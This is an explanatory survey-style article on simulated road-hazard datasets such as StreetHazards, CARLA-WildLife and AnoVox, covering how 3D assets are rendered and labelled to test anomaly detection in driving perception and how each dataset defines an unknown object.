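# Rendered hazard datasets for testing driving perception

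## Why road hazards are rendered instead of photographed

A rendered hazard dataset is a set of labelled road images, sometimes with laser-scanner data, generated in a computer simulation. To make one, researchers place a ready-made 3D model of an object (an asset), such as a sofa or a kangaroo, in a simulated street and compute what a car's sensors would record. They then run a driving vision system, the system under test, on the images and measure whether it detects the object. StreetHazards, from 2019, is the best-known example, and the later AnoVox adds laser scans. Researchers use simulators even though real roads have debris on them, partly because of how driving perception works and partly because of what it takes to photograph a hazard and label the picture.

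### Debris on real roads

The official US figure, based on federal crash data, is about 440 deaths involving road debris in 2010. The newest estimate, from AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), is much lower, averaging 72 deaths a year from 2018 to 2023, along with 5,467 injuries and about 53,000 police-reported crashes. The national databases lack the detail to show whether debris played a part in a crash, so the foundation's researchers read 901 Michigan police reports on crashes whose codes suggested debris, worked out how often debris was actually involved, and applied those shares to the national numbers. For fatal and serious crashes, the codes were right only 28% of the time, which may explain some of the drop from 440. Vehicle parts, mostly tyres, accounted for 29% of the debris crashes in the Michigan sample, and fallen cargo such as mattresses,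 sofas and kayaks for another 19%. Nearly half of the estimated deaths occurred when a driver avoided the object and then crashed.

Self-driving and partly self-driving cars also encounter road hazards. In September 2025, two men set out from San Diego to cross the United States in a Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person watches. About 60 miles in, the car hit a metal ramp at roughly 75 miles per hour without braking or swerving, InsideEVs reported. *Coast-to-Coast Tesla Full Self-Driving Trip Comes With $22,000 Bill After 60 Miles* (CleanTechnica, 2025) reports that its writer zoomed in on a clip of the collision and still could not tell what the car had struck.

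The official record is fuller for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked the company about seven collisions with chains or gates. Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was hurt, and the company recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to how the system detected the barrier or how it responded, without separating the two. A car can detect an object and still hit it. In Phoenix in May 2026, a Waymo car clipped a piece of debris after it had begun to steer around it, according to a crash report that the company filed with NHTSA (2026). A crash depends on both whether the car detected the object and what it did next, whereas a test on labelled images involves no driving and measures only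 detection.

### What a perception system outputs

An automated car's perception system turns raw sensor data into a description that the planning software can use. The data comes from cameras and, in many cars, a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. One common form of description is a labeled box around each object. Semantic segmentation is more detailed and assigns every pixel of the image to a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian.

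A segmentation model is a neural network trained on images whose pixels people labelled by hand. The usual 19 classes come from Cityscapes, a 2016 dataset of about 5,000 street images from Europe. They are road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. Other driving datasets sometimes add classes, such as tricycles in one from China. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, by Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, points out that these datasets still keep the basic 19 for compatibility.

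For each pixel the network computes 19 scores, $z_1$ to $z_{19}$, and typically converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j}}$$

The pixel then gets the class with the highest $p_k$. The probabilities always add up to one across the listed classes, even when the object belongs to none of them. Suppose a mattress lies in the lane. The network has no score for "mattress" or "something else", so it might give a pixel on the mattress 60% wall, 25% car and a little of every other class, and the finished map would show a piece of wall. Worse, the map might show road. Adding a twentieth class called "other" doesn't solve this, because the network would learn that class only from the examples its trainers happened to collect.

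Networks often assign a strange object to a familiar class with high probability, so low confidence is not a reliable warning. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark of real road images, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) give this overconfidence as a reason why uncertainty alone won't find the object. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with lidar, where their baseline models tended to label strange objects as familiar ones with high confidence. Anomaly segmentation is therefore a separate task, in which a method scores every pixel by how likely it is to belong to an object from outside the training data.

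### Unfamiliar, anomalous, dangerous

An out-of-distribution (OOD) object is one whose type or appearance was missing from the model's training data. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) classes a kangaroo as OOD for a model trained only on city scenes. It also includes a vehicle with a large bullbar and ordinary things in unfamiliar light or weather.

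An anomaly is a departure from a stated normality, meaning the objects, places, weather and behaviour that the training data contains. Researchers differ widely on what counts as a departure. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, observe that work on single images mostly uses the word for an object from an unseen category, such as a lion in the driving lane, while work on video often uses it for odd behaviour, such as a traffic violation. Chan and colleagues define an anomaly narrowly, as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data, so a car in a new colour doesn't qualify.

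A hazard is an object that could cause harm if the vehicle failed to notice it, whether or not similar objects appeared in the model's training data.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree, which is a hazard and an anomaly but is not OOD by category. "Vegetation" is on the Cityscapes list, and the training images are full of trees. The tree is anomalous only because it lies across the road. An aircraft in the sky above the street, by contrast, is OOD for a Cityscapes model but no danger to the car.

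Familiar hazards cause real collisions. In May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed the conditions for such a collision, including that the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score". Poles are also on the Cityscapes list, so a test made up only of strange objects would probably have missed this fault.

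### Why real pictures are scarce

Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, with about one police-reported debris crash for every 60 million miles. Drivers pass debris without crashing far more often, but a team that films ordinary driving will still wait a long time to record any. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded several hours of ordinary driving for their dataset and marked the moments when something lay on the road. Two of their 70 labelled sequences with anomalies came from this footage, and they staged the other 68.

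Staging a hazard is itself dangerous because it puts an obstacle on a road that other people may use. The STU team chose a quiet, slow road and worked in groups of four, with a spotter at each end, one person to place the object, and a driver who kept to 50 km/h or less. If a spotter reported an approaching vehicle, the team stopped recording and cleared the road at once. Nobody can responsibly use this method to record a ramp at 75 miles per hour or a child's toy in heavy traffic.

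People then have to label the recorded images and laser scans by hand, drawing outlines to give every pixel or laser point its correct label, known as the ground truth. Each annotator on STU spent about four hours on a first pass over a scene and two more on corrections. Laskar and colleagues trained seven annotators until they reached 95% accuracy on Cityscapes labels, then employed them for two months. Even careful labelling can leave problems for later users. Lost and Found, a German dataset from 2016, includes children and bicycles among its anomalies although Cityscapes contains both, and Chan and colleagues also found labelling mistakes in it.

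### Five ways around the shortage

*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 datasets and sorts them by where the anomalies came from. The oldest method is to place objects on real roads and record them. Lost and Found, the first dataset to concentrate on small road hazards, shows 42 types of object on streets and car parks around Stuttgart. RoadObstacle21, one half of SegmentMeIfYouCan, has stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Germany and Switzerland. These recordings have real sensors and real light, but the streets are mostly empty. A dataset can also have many images but little variety. Lost and Found's test images come from only 13 scenes because its makers took many frames from each video.

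Web images bring more variety. The RoadAnomaly21 dataset in SegmentMeIfYouCan has 100 web photographs of street scenes, containing 26 kinds of object, including animals and unusual vehicles. Anomalies fill about 14% of the pixels, against 0.12% in RoadObstacle21, the benchmark's other dataset. The objects may be so large because people tend to post pictures in which the unusual object is easy to see.

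An easier method is to withhold a known class. The researcher removes every image containing, say, motorcycles from an existing labelled dataset, trains a model on the rest, and treats motorcycles as the unknown. BDD-Anomaly gets 810 test images this way, and Vistas-NP gets 11,167 by withholding people. This method needs no extra labelling, but any real driving system would have been trained on the "unknown" class.

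Pasting means cutting an object out of one photograph and blending it into another. The software records where it pastes the object, so nobody has to label it by hand. Fishyscapes, a 2019 benchmark, pastes sofas, sheep and other objects onto Cityscapes streets to make 1,000 test images. It also includes a relabelled selection from Lost and Found that leaves out the children and bicycles. Pasting can make images less realistic. In WD-Pascal, another pasted dataset, Bogdoll and colleagues found incomplete animals of varying size.

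The two main recorded datasets of 2025 are larger and closer to ordinary traffic. STU combines data from eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar, with labels on the lidar points. Laskar and colleagues created ISSU without staging, by labelling anomalies already present in footage from Indian roads: tyres, bins, animals, piles of stones and deep potholes. They left out auto-rickshaws as too common to be anomalies. They also labelled the 19 known classes, so that a single test can measure how a model handles familiar and unfamiliar things together.

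| Recorded dataset | Year | Source of the objects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2016 | Staged | 2,104 images |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 2019 | Selection from Lost and Found | 275 test images, 100 for validation |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 2021 | Web | 100 test images, 10 for validation |
| RoadObstacle21 | 2021 | Staged | 327 test images, 30 for validation |
| STU | 2025 | 68 staged sequences, 2 from ordinary driving | 8,022 test scans, 1,960 for validation |
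| ISSU | 2025 | Found in road footage | 980 test images, 1,140 test video frames |

These are small numbers for a field that trains on tens of thousands of images. Full simulation removes the limit. It can put any object anywhere, at any speed and in any weather, without endangering anyone or paying annotators, but the images look less like real roads. Chan and colleagues call synthetic images unrealistic and unrepresentative of what can happen in the world, and Laskar and colleagues write that few people use StreetHazards because its pictures differ so much from photographs. Nekrasov and colleagues, who otherwise think well of simulation, criticize the sizes of the objects and the imitation of the sensors. These criticisms may be right, but all three teams had some reason to stress them because they were introducing their own recorded datasets.

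### Engine, simulator, library

Teams that render hazards usually start from a game engine, the software underneath most modern video games, rather than writing their own graphics code. The engine stores a scene as 3D shapes, each a mesh of small triangles with an image (a texture) wrapped over it, along with lamps, a sun and rules for how things move and collide. It computes the view from a given camera position many times a second. It also records which shape produced each pixel, which makes automatic ground truth possible.

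A driving simulator such as CARLA provides the road scene. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues released CARLA in 2017. It is free, open-source and built on the Unreal Engine. It includes ready-made towns, cars and pedestrians, and lets the user set the weather and the time of day. The user can also mount virtual sensors on a car, including a colour camera, a lidar and a camera that outputs the class of every pixel. CARLA's objects are mostly ones found on ordinary streets, so unusual objects have to come from another source.

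The 3D models used to render hazards come from model libraries. ShapeNet, an academic collection from Princeton, Stanford and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, has a cleaned-up core of about 51,000 models in 55 categories. ModelNet, also from Princeton, has about 128,000 models in 662 categories. Commercial collections such as Digimation's Model Bank contain models that artists made for film, advertising and games, usually with better textures. The academic libraries grew out of research on recognising shapes, which doesn't require objects to have their true relative sizes. Many of their files have no reliable real-world scale, so whoever adds a model to a road scene has to choose its size.

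## How a 3D model becomes a labelled test image

Choosing the model's size is one of several decisions between the library and the finished test image. StreetHazards is a useful example because most later datasets follow its steps with one or two changes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team built it with CARLA and the Unreal Engine, which took several months of customising and testing before foreign objects would fit properly into a scene. The work has since become easier. Pani (2025), in *A new benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation in driving scenes*, produced a CARLA dataset for a master's thesis, using a script that runs the simulator through its programming interface.

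### From asset to labelled image

To import an asset, the builder converts the file to the engine's format, attaches the textures to the surfaces and sets the size. An object that should fall over or stop a car also needs a collision shape, a simplified outline that the physics software uses in place of the full mesh. Hendrycks and colleagues imported 250 models from Digimation's Model Bank and from ShapeNetSem, a part of ShapeNet with extra annotations. They skipped trees, foliage and playground equipment because CARLA's towns already contain them.

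The object then needs a label. CARLA gives everything in a scene a class number, normally based on the project folder that holds the asset. A second camera, in the same position as the colour camera, writes these numbers into a separate image called the mask. StreetHazards has 12 ordinary classes and a thirteenth, added for anomalies. The ordinary classes resemble the 19 in Cityscapes but are coarser. For example, all vehicles share one class, and a background class takes whatever fits none of the others.

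A mask generated by the renderer follows every chair leg exactly and takes almost no work to make. Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022) made both a real dataset and a simulated one, CARLA-WildLife, for *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval*. They labelled only every eighth frame of the real videos by hand, 1,129 in all, while CARLA labelled every frame of the simulated ones. But if someone files an asset in the wrong folder, every image of it gets the wrong label. A shadow also takes the class of the surface it falls on, so a detector that flags an object's shadow on the road is counted as wrong, even though the shadow would help a driver notice the object.

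The next step is to position the object in the scene. Hendrycks and colleagues modified CARLA to insert objects anywhere while the simulation ran, and many ended up away from the road. Maag and colleagues placed theirs by hand in the Unreal Editor, a program for building scenes. *Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that makes an object appear 10 to 50 metres ahead of the moving car. Placing objects by hand lets the builder check each scene by eye, but filling hundreds of videos requires a rule.

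The builder also sets the sun, clouds and rain. The engine recalculates the lighting for each frame, so the same sofa in the same lane can appear at noon, at dusk and in a downpour without new labelling. StreetHazards varies all of these, whereas CARLA-WildLife has only clear days.

Finally, the engine renders the colour image and the mask. Both must show the same instant, or the mask will be slightly out of place when the scene is moving. Maag and colleagues' program therefore pauses the simulation at each step, waits for the engine to finish rendering, and saves every sensor's output before continuing.

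StreetHazards supplies its own training images as well as test images, all at 1280 by 720 pixels. The 5,125 training pairs of image and mask come from three CARLA towns, and the 1,031 validation pairs come from a fourth. Only the 1,500 test pairs, which come from a fifth and a sixth town, contain anomalies.

StreetHazards includes training images because a network that has seen only photographs may treat everything in a simulated street as anomalous. Training on CARLA's towns teaches the network what is normal there. Because the test uses different towns, the network cannot recognise a street from training and flag whatever has changed, but some ordinary buildings and junctions are also new to it. *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) lists StreetHazards as having a shift between its normal data and its test data. The paper doesn't give the reason, but the change of towns is a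 likely one. The shift is probably mild, since a 2023 survey by Bogdoll and colleagues found that the towns vary only slightly and share a theme.

### Why render an object instead of pasting it

Hendrycks and colleagues rendered anomalies as part of the scene because they distrusted pasted ones. A pasted sheep may have a faint seam around its outline, face the camera at an angle that doesn't suit the slope of the road, or be lit from the left while the parked cars are lit from the right. Most lenses also bend different colours by slightly different amounts, which produces coloured fringes that grow towards the corners of the picture, and a pasted object keeps the fringes from the camera that originally photographed it.

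A detector that picks up on such traces can score well without being able to recognise an unfamiliar object. It would then miss a sheep on a real road, because a real sheep has no seam around it. To illustrate the lighting problem, Hendrycks and colleagues drew arrows on a Fishyscapes image showing where the light seemed to come from in different parts of the scene, and the arrows pointed in inconsistent directions. They also point out that forensic software already uses such inconsistencies to detect doctored photographs.

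Rendering avoids these faults because the object is part of the 3D scene before the image is rendered. The same sun lights the sheep and the road, a parked car in front of the sheep hides its legs, and the same virtual lens is used for the whole frame.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue convincingly that rendered anomalies are much harder to detect than pasted ones, but they support the claim with only a picture. They report no test of the same detectors on the same objects in both forms. The low scores on StreetHazards aren't enough to confirm the claim, since its scenes, objects and training images all differ from those of Fishyscapes.

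Fishyscapes takes two precautions against detectors that respond to signs of pasting, according to the survey by Bogdoll and colleagues. It alters the background photographs as well, so that a method can't succeed merely by finding pixels that differ from the original. It also includes pasted objects from known classes, such as cars, because a detector that flags one of these as an anomaly is reacting to the pasting.

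### Cues that rendering can leave behind

Rendering removes the seam, but CARLA's artists made the town and other people made the anomalies, with different tools and for different purposes. In principle, a detector could learn to find whatever doesn't match CARLA's style.

Several details could make an object look out of place. Its texture may be sharper or blurrier than the surfaces around it. A mesh with few triangles gives a round object, such as a ball, a visibly angular outline. Many library models have a colour texture but no data on how glossy each part is, so they may look dry on a wet street. An object also seems to float if it sits a few centimetres too high or lacks a contact shadow, the thin dark line where it meets the ground.

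These are reasonable suspicions, but the papers on StreetHazards, CARLA-WildLife and AnoVox report no experiment that varies texture quality, polygon count or contact shadows on its own. The existing evidence is judgement by eye. In the survey, Bogdoll and colleagues call CARLA-WildLife's objects more realistic than those of StreetHazards and attribute the difference to a newer version of the Unreal Engine. Two of the survey's four authors helped to make CARLA-WildLife. The added realism may also come as much from the assets, which were taken from Unreal's free collection, as from the engine.

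StreetHazards could have had a check like the one in Fishyscapes. The Model Bank trees that Hendrycks and colleagues left out would have been ideal for it, because trees are a familiar class but these came from an unfamiliar source. A detector that flagged them and ignored CARLA's own trees would have been responding to style.

Tian and colleagues measured an effect of changing the whole image's appearance. They recorded videos in CARLA and saved the engine's intermediate results for each frame, including depth, surface direction, base colour and roughness. A neural network then used these to restyle every frame to look like real photographs, once in the style of Cityscapes and once in the style of nuScenes, both datasets of real driving. The intermediate results help keep shapes and materials in place while the look changes.

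The team ran five anomaly detectors on all three versions. One of the scores was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is higher when a method ranks anomalous pixels above normal ones. SML scored 67% on the original CARLA frames, 38% in the Cityscapes style and 26% in the nuScenes style, while RPL scored 65%, 70% and 69%. SML was the best of the five on the original frames, and RPL was the best on both repainted versions.

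The look of a simulated street can change which detector performs best. It is unclear which part of the look is responsible, because the network repaints the object and the road together. Tian and colleagues also don't say whether they retrained the detectors for each style. If they didn't, SML's score may have dropped because ordinary road no longer resembled its training images, rather than because the repainting removed a visual cue that gave the object away.

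The surrounding scene can also hint at which object is the anomaly. CARLA-WildLife has no other vehicles or people, so a method that flags anything standing on the road would do well on it. Bogdoll and colleagues describe this as a general problem with earlier datasets, and they place the anomalies in AnoVox among traffic.

### From single pictures to whole drives

CARLA-WildLife's main addition is usable video, in 26 sequences recorded across eight CARLA maps. The sequences contain 18 types of object, such as dogs, canoes and traffic cones. A virtual Audi TT drives towards the objects at up to 50 km/h and records ten frames a second. Each object keeps one identity throughout a sequence, so researchers can test whether a method can follow an object after first detecting it. The team intends the dataset for testing only and warns that methods trained on it could overfit.

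It also has the distance to every pixel and the shortest distance from the car to each object. Distance matters because it determines how many pixels a detector has to work with. An object of height $h$ at distance $d$ has a height in the image of about

$$h_{\text{pixels}} = \frac{f \cdot h}{d}, \qquad f = \frac{W}{2\tan(\theta/2)}$$

where $W$ is the image width in pixels and $\theta$ is the camera's horizontal field of view. With CARLA's default of 90 degrees and CARLA-WildLife's width of 1,920 pixels, $f$ is 960. A backpack half a metre tall is thus 48 pixels high at 10 metres but only 12 at 40 metres. Maag and colleagues could sort their results by distance and found, as one would expect, that detection was poor for far-off objects. Measuring the same thing on a real road takes extra work. For their real videos they relied on markings on the street.

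Each AnoVox scenario lasts 20 seconds and has 200 frames, recorded at ten frames a second. At some point on its route, the car encounters either one of 178 strange objects or a vehicle ahead that brakes abruptly. In the object scenarios, the strange object is visible in about 15% of the camera frames, so the recordings also contain long stretches in which any alarm is false.

Bogdoll and colleagues began with a written definition of normality. It covers the recording car, its sensors and how it drives, the towns, weather and time of day, and the other road users and their behaviour. The training data keeps to this definition. They argue that this would be impossible with real recordings, because a fleet that films enough training material will also film some oddities without anyone noticing. In the simulator, they know that the network was not trained on images of the test objects.

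In CARLA, a strange object on the road causes a traffic jam, and the recording car would get stuck behind it. The software therefore removes vehicles near the starting point and on the direct path to the object, and reroutes any others about to enter the blocked lane. It also turns the traffic lights along the car's route green so that the car arrives before the 20 seconds are up. Rerouted vehicles switch to a driving program that isn't in the training data, so strictly speaking they are anomalies too. AnoVox labels these vehicles separately so that testers can leave them out of the score.

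On a real road, brake lights and swerving cars often warn drivers of a hazard before it comes into view. AnoVox's traffic management removes many of these cues, which makes the scenes less natural than they look. The recording car also doesn't react to the object, so it stays on its route and hits it.

AnoVox also introduces a shared form of ground truth for cameras and lidar. Camera methods score pixels and lidar methods score points in space, so their results are hard to compare. AnoVox divides the space around the car into half-metre cubes called voxels. The full grid measures 100 by 100 by 64 metres and has 5.12 million voxels. A voxel counts as anomalous if the recorded point nearest its centre belongs to an anomaly, and every method's scores are converted to the same grid.

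Because each voxel holds a single class, the conversion can remove a small object from a frame altogether. Camera methods also need the distance to each pixel, and AnoVox gives them the simulator's exact values. A car with only cameras would have to estimate these distances from the image. The team tried this, but the estimates weren't good enough.

Bogdoll and colleagues say that their anomalies involve no domain shift because the same engine renders the anomalies and the training data. This is true of the light and the camera, but the anomalies may still differ in style because the team collected the objects itself and added them to CARLA.

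Tian and colleagues recorded their simulated dataset at 60 frames a second to account for the time a detector takes to respond. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres between frames at ten frames a second, and about 23 centimetres at 60. Their slowest detector took 587 milliseconds to process each frame, during which the car would travel about eight metres. The simulator had labelled every frame, so they could compare the detector's output with the correct mask for the moment when it finished.

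In *SDAC*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues sort their anomalies into subsets. One has new types of vehicle, another has small obstacles, and a third has rain and fog but no new objects. The accident subset shows overturned vehicles and people lying on the road. For sequences that lead up to a crash, the team wrote scenarios in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes, and left some values unspecified, such as the speed of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus. They then searched for values that make the situation dangerous. *CarlAnomaly*, a set of 500 manually verified test clips, includes faulty traffic lights, instant changes of weather, and vanishing objects, which have no counterpart on a real road.

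| Simulated dataset | Sensor data | Size | Own training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | Camera | 1,500 test images | Yes |
| CARLA-WildLife | Camera, distance | 1,210 test frames | No |
| AnoVox | Camera, distance, lidar | 245,600 frames, training included | Yes |
| Tian and colleagues | Camera, distance, surface data | 120,000 frames, training included | Yes |
| SDAC, single-frame part | Camera, lidar | 4,102 frames, training included | Yes |

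### Faults of the simulator

A simulator's defects pass into the dataset. StreetHazards' images form sequences, but the camera car moves so inconsistently that Bogdoll and colleagues suspected in their survey that somebody had steered it by hand. This could make results misleading for methods that compare neighbouring frames, because they rely on smooth motion, but it doesn't affect methods that process one image at a time.

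CARLA's simulated drivers also make mistakes. While generating AnoVox, Bogdoll and colleagues found unplanned collisions with pedestrians in some scenarios. The automatic labels describe only what each object is, so the pixels were still labelled "vehicle" and "pedestrian", and a detector that correctly flagged the collision as abnormal would have been marked wrong. The team deleted these scenarios from the test data. They also removed training scenarios in which other vehicles braked hard, because the network would otherwise have learned to treat the sudden stops in the test data as normal.

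The virtual sensors are also simplified. Maag and colleagues switched off motion blur, so their frames are sharper than a real camera's would be at 50 km/h. This affects the object and the street alike, so a model can't use it to pick out the object. Bogdoll and colleagues wanted to include radar in AnoVox but decided that CARLA's simulated radar was too crude to be useful.

CARLA's assets can also become outdated, because they depend on the version of the Unreal Engine that the simulator uses and researchers can't simply open them in a newer one. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) needed the assets to test attacks on object detectors, so they moved eight towns, with their objects and materials, from CARLA's Unreal 5.5 to Unreal 5.7. They published the result as a library that works without the rest of CARLA. The converted project has 14,142 files and takes up about 18 gigabytes.

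A number of blueprints, the small visual programs that control how objects behave in Unreal, failed to convert, and the team deleted them. It also could not share certain third-party items, including scanned models of people, because of their licences. Two of CARLA's ten towns were never part of the open-source release, so outsiders cannot update them.

A new engine can improve light and reflections, but it leaves old textures unchanged. Phute and colleagues found Town 10 the most realistic and Town 3 visibly less detailed, and they set five of their ten test scenes in Town 10. A hazard dataset that uses many towns therefore has backgrounds of uneven quality, and the same imported object may stand out more in some towns than in others.

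Updating the engine and assets also makes it harder to compare results over time. StreetHazards is a fixed set of image files, so a detector from 2026 is tested on the same pictures as one from 2019. AnoVox can also be shared as short scenario descriptions, from which other researchers generate the images themselves. This avoids transferring hundreds of gigabytes, but if they ran the same descriptions on an updated engine with converted assets, the pictures would differ and new scores would not be comparable with old ones.

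### The same scene with and without the object

A simulator can also do something that is almost impossible on a real road, which is to record one scene twice with a single difference. The builder renders a frame with the mattress in the lane, hides the mattress and renders the frame again. The sun, the clouds and every other car stay exactly where they were. If $s_i$ is the anomaly score that a detector gives to pixel $i$, the effect of the object on that pixel is

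$$\Delta_i = s_i(\text{with object}) - s_i(\text{without object})$$

An ordinary test measures only how the detector responds when the object is present. Suppose a detector flags 70% of the pixels on a mattress in the road. If it also flags 60% of the same patch of road without the mattress, perhaps because the asphalt there has a dark repair, the mattress accounts for only ten percentage points. Differences outside the object's outline show whether the detector also responds to the shadow or becomes less certain about the road nearby.

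The comparison works only if the object is the sole difference between the two images. Pausing the simulation and hiding the object for a single frame keeps everything else the same. Replaying the entire drive without the object does not, because AnoVox found that a solid object alters the traffic around it, so the two recordings would show different scenes after a few seconds.

The papers on StreetHazards, CARLA-WildLife and AnoVox describe no such pairs. Tian and colleagues' repainted videos come closest, since they keep the scene and change its look, but the object is present in every version. A builder could also use pairs to test the suspected cues, by leaving the object in place and either switching off only its shadow or replacing its mesh with a coarser one, then measuring how much the detector's score changes.

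## Which objects count as unknown

A simulator can render any 3D model, so the builder of a hazard dataset has to decide which objects a detector should treat as unknown. This choice determines what a high score means. A detector that detects every whale might still miss a tyre, and a network that correctly recognises a fire engine as a vehicle can lose marks if the dataset counts fire engines as unknown.

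### What StreetHazards contains

Hendrycks and colleagues list about a hundred kinds of object. Thirty are animals, including cows, dogs and sheep, but also whales, dinosaurs, seahorses and shrimps. The vehicles include tractors, fire engines and motorcycles, as well as submarines, pirate ships and a zeppelin. The rest are weapons, kitchen appliances, furniture, electronics, musical instruments, gym equipment and spacecraft.

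The team excluded plants and playground equipment because CARLA already has them, but it didn't apply the same rule to vehicles. Motorcycles and fire engines count as anomalies in the test images, even though "vehicle" is a training class and CARLA has its own motorcycles.

Suppose a network trained on cars and vans gives a fire engine a 97% probability of being a vehicle. This is the right answer for a driving system, which should keep its distance from a fire engine as from any lorry. But many anomaly detectors treat low confidence as the sign of an unknown object, so they would give the fire engine a low anomaly score, and the benchmark would count a miss. A network that recognises fewer kinds of vehicle would be less confident, and could therefore score better on this part of the list.

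Whether the label is a mistake depends on how OOD is defined. Maag and colleagues also count an object as OOD if it belongs to a known class but looks decisively different from the training examples, which could cover a fire engine. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reserves "OOD" for categories missing from training and uses "anomaly" for rare members of a known category, such as an unusual vehicle. The whale is OOD under these definitions, and the fire engine is an anomaly. StreetHazards users would have to relabel the images to score the two separately, because all 250 object models share one anomaly class.

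Even the whale is not a completely clear case of an unknown object, because a network could reasonably assign it to the catch-all "background" class. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the background probability as the anomaly score, it ranked anomalous pixels above normal ones only slightly more often than chance.

### Four rules for the unknown

Other designers have used more explicit rules. The table shows whether some awkward cases would count as anomalies under four of these rules, as the named datasets use them.

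| Rule | Bicycle ahead | Tree fallen across the road | Dog in the lane | Aircraft overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the Cityscapes classes (RoadAnomaly21) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Withheld from training (BDD-Anomaly) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Able to cause a dangerous street scene (CARLA-WildLife) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Absent from a specified training set (AnoVox) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

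Most benchmarks of real images treat an object as unknown if it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. This rule is easy to apply to a sofa but, as Chan and colleagues admit, harder to apply to a rickshaw, because the boundary between cars, vans and rickshaws is fuzzy. Cityscapes images also contain regions outside the 19 classes. A network sees these regions during training, so their contents aren't strictly new to it. Bogdoll and colleagues make the same point about dogs, which typically appear in driving datasets without a label.

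Whether a traffic cone counts as unknown depends on the list of known classes. nuImages, a driving dataset from the makers of nuScenes, labels cones as their own class, while RoadAnomaly21 treats them as anomalies. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained on nuImages and had to drop cones and barriers from their known classes to avoid a contradiction with the test. A good score under the Cityscapes rule shows that a detector finds objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, but not that the network had never seen those objects or that they were dangerous.

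Chan and colleagues responded to the fuzzy boundaries by adding a second task, in which any object on the road surface counts as an obstacle, whatever its category. This is closer to what driving requires. However, they chose only obstacles that are also anomalies for RoadObstacle21, so a detector could do well on the task and still overlook a bicycle lying in the lane.

BDD-Anomaly treats motorcycles, bicycles and trains as unknown objects by withholding them from training. Hendrycks and colleagues built it from 8,000 labelled images in BDD100K, an American driving dataset. Its main advantage is that the images are real and the objects appear where they belong, so a model can't detect them from odd lighting or an odd location.

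But three classes offer little variety, and the score probably depends mostly on bicycles, since BDD100K as a whole has 10,229 bicycles, 4,296 motorcycles and 180 trains. Withholding bicycles and motorcycles presumably also removed most of their riders from the training images, although riders aren't one of the three anomalous classes. A good score shows that a detector can find one ordinary kind of road user that was missing from its training images.

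Maag and colleagues chose objects for CARLA-WildLife that could make a street scene hazardous. Six of the 18 types are animals: dogs, pigs, wolves, foxes, crocodiles and crows. The others are canoes, jet skis, wheelbarrows, pallets, tarpaulins, folded cartons, bags of concrete, traffic cones, barriers, backpacks, exercise balls and gym benches. The selection takes some judgement, since crows usually fly away and crocodiles are a danger on few roads.

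They also required that CARLA's standard labels not cover the object, so the dataset tests only objects that are both dangerous and unlisted. The fallen tree is excluded because "vegetation" is a standard label. A good score under this rule bears fairly directly on safety, but it doesn't measure performance on familiar hazards, such as the utility pole that a Waymo car hit in Phoenix.

**A specified training set.** Bogdoll and colleagues object that a list of class names need not match what a network was trained on. In AnoVox, a table of normality describes the training data instead:

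| Part of normality | What the AnoVox training data contains |
|---|---|
| Recording car | A 2020 Lincoln MKZ with a stated set of sensors, driven by CARLA's "behavior agent" |
| Places | Eight CARLA towns |
| Weather and light | 13 combinations of clear, cloudy, wet or rainy weather with noon or sunset |
| Road users | Vehicles and pedestrians from CARLA's own library |
| Their behaviour | CARLA's standard software for traffic and for pedestrians |

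Anything outside the table counts as abnormal. This rule covers more than objects, since an ordinary street at midnight would also be new to the network. It also covers the fallen tree. AnoVox includes trees that CARLA's towns don't have and sets them up to topple over, and these count as anomalies even though the network was trained on other trees.

The 178 anomalous objects fall into six groups. The largest is "special", a miscellaneous group of 67 that includes Pokémon characters. Bogdoll and colleagues defend including these characters by arguing that some could appear as costumes or cuddly toys. The other groups are 53 household objects, 33 animals, 12 natural objects such as rocks, nine large objects that fall over, and four aircraft, including a hot-air balloon. Only the special, household and animal groups appear in the automatically generated scenes. The others need more space, so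 the team arranged them by hand in an open area.

Under this rule, a good score shows that a detector flagged something absent from its driving data, and anyone can check this against the table. The first results were poor. Bogdoll and colleagues trained two detectors on AnoVox data without anomalies. In one scene with a cow, the camera method flagged only parts of the animal's outline, while the lidar method rated the cow no more anomalous than the ground and mostly classified it as a car.

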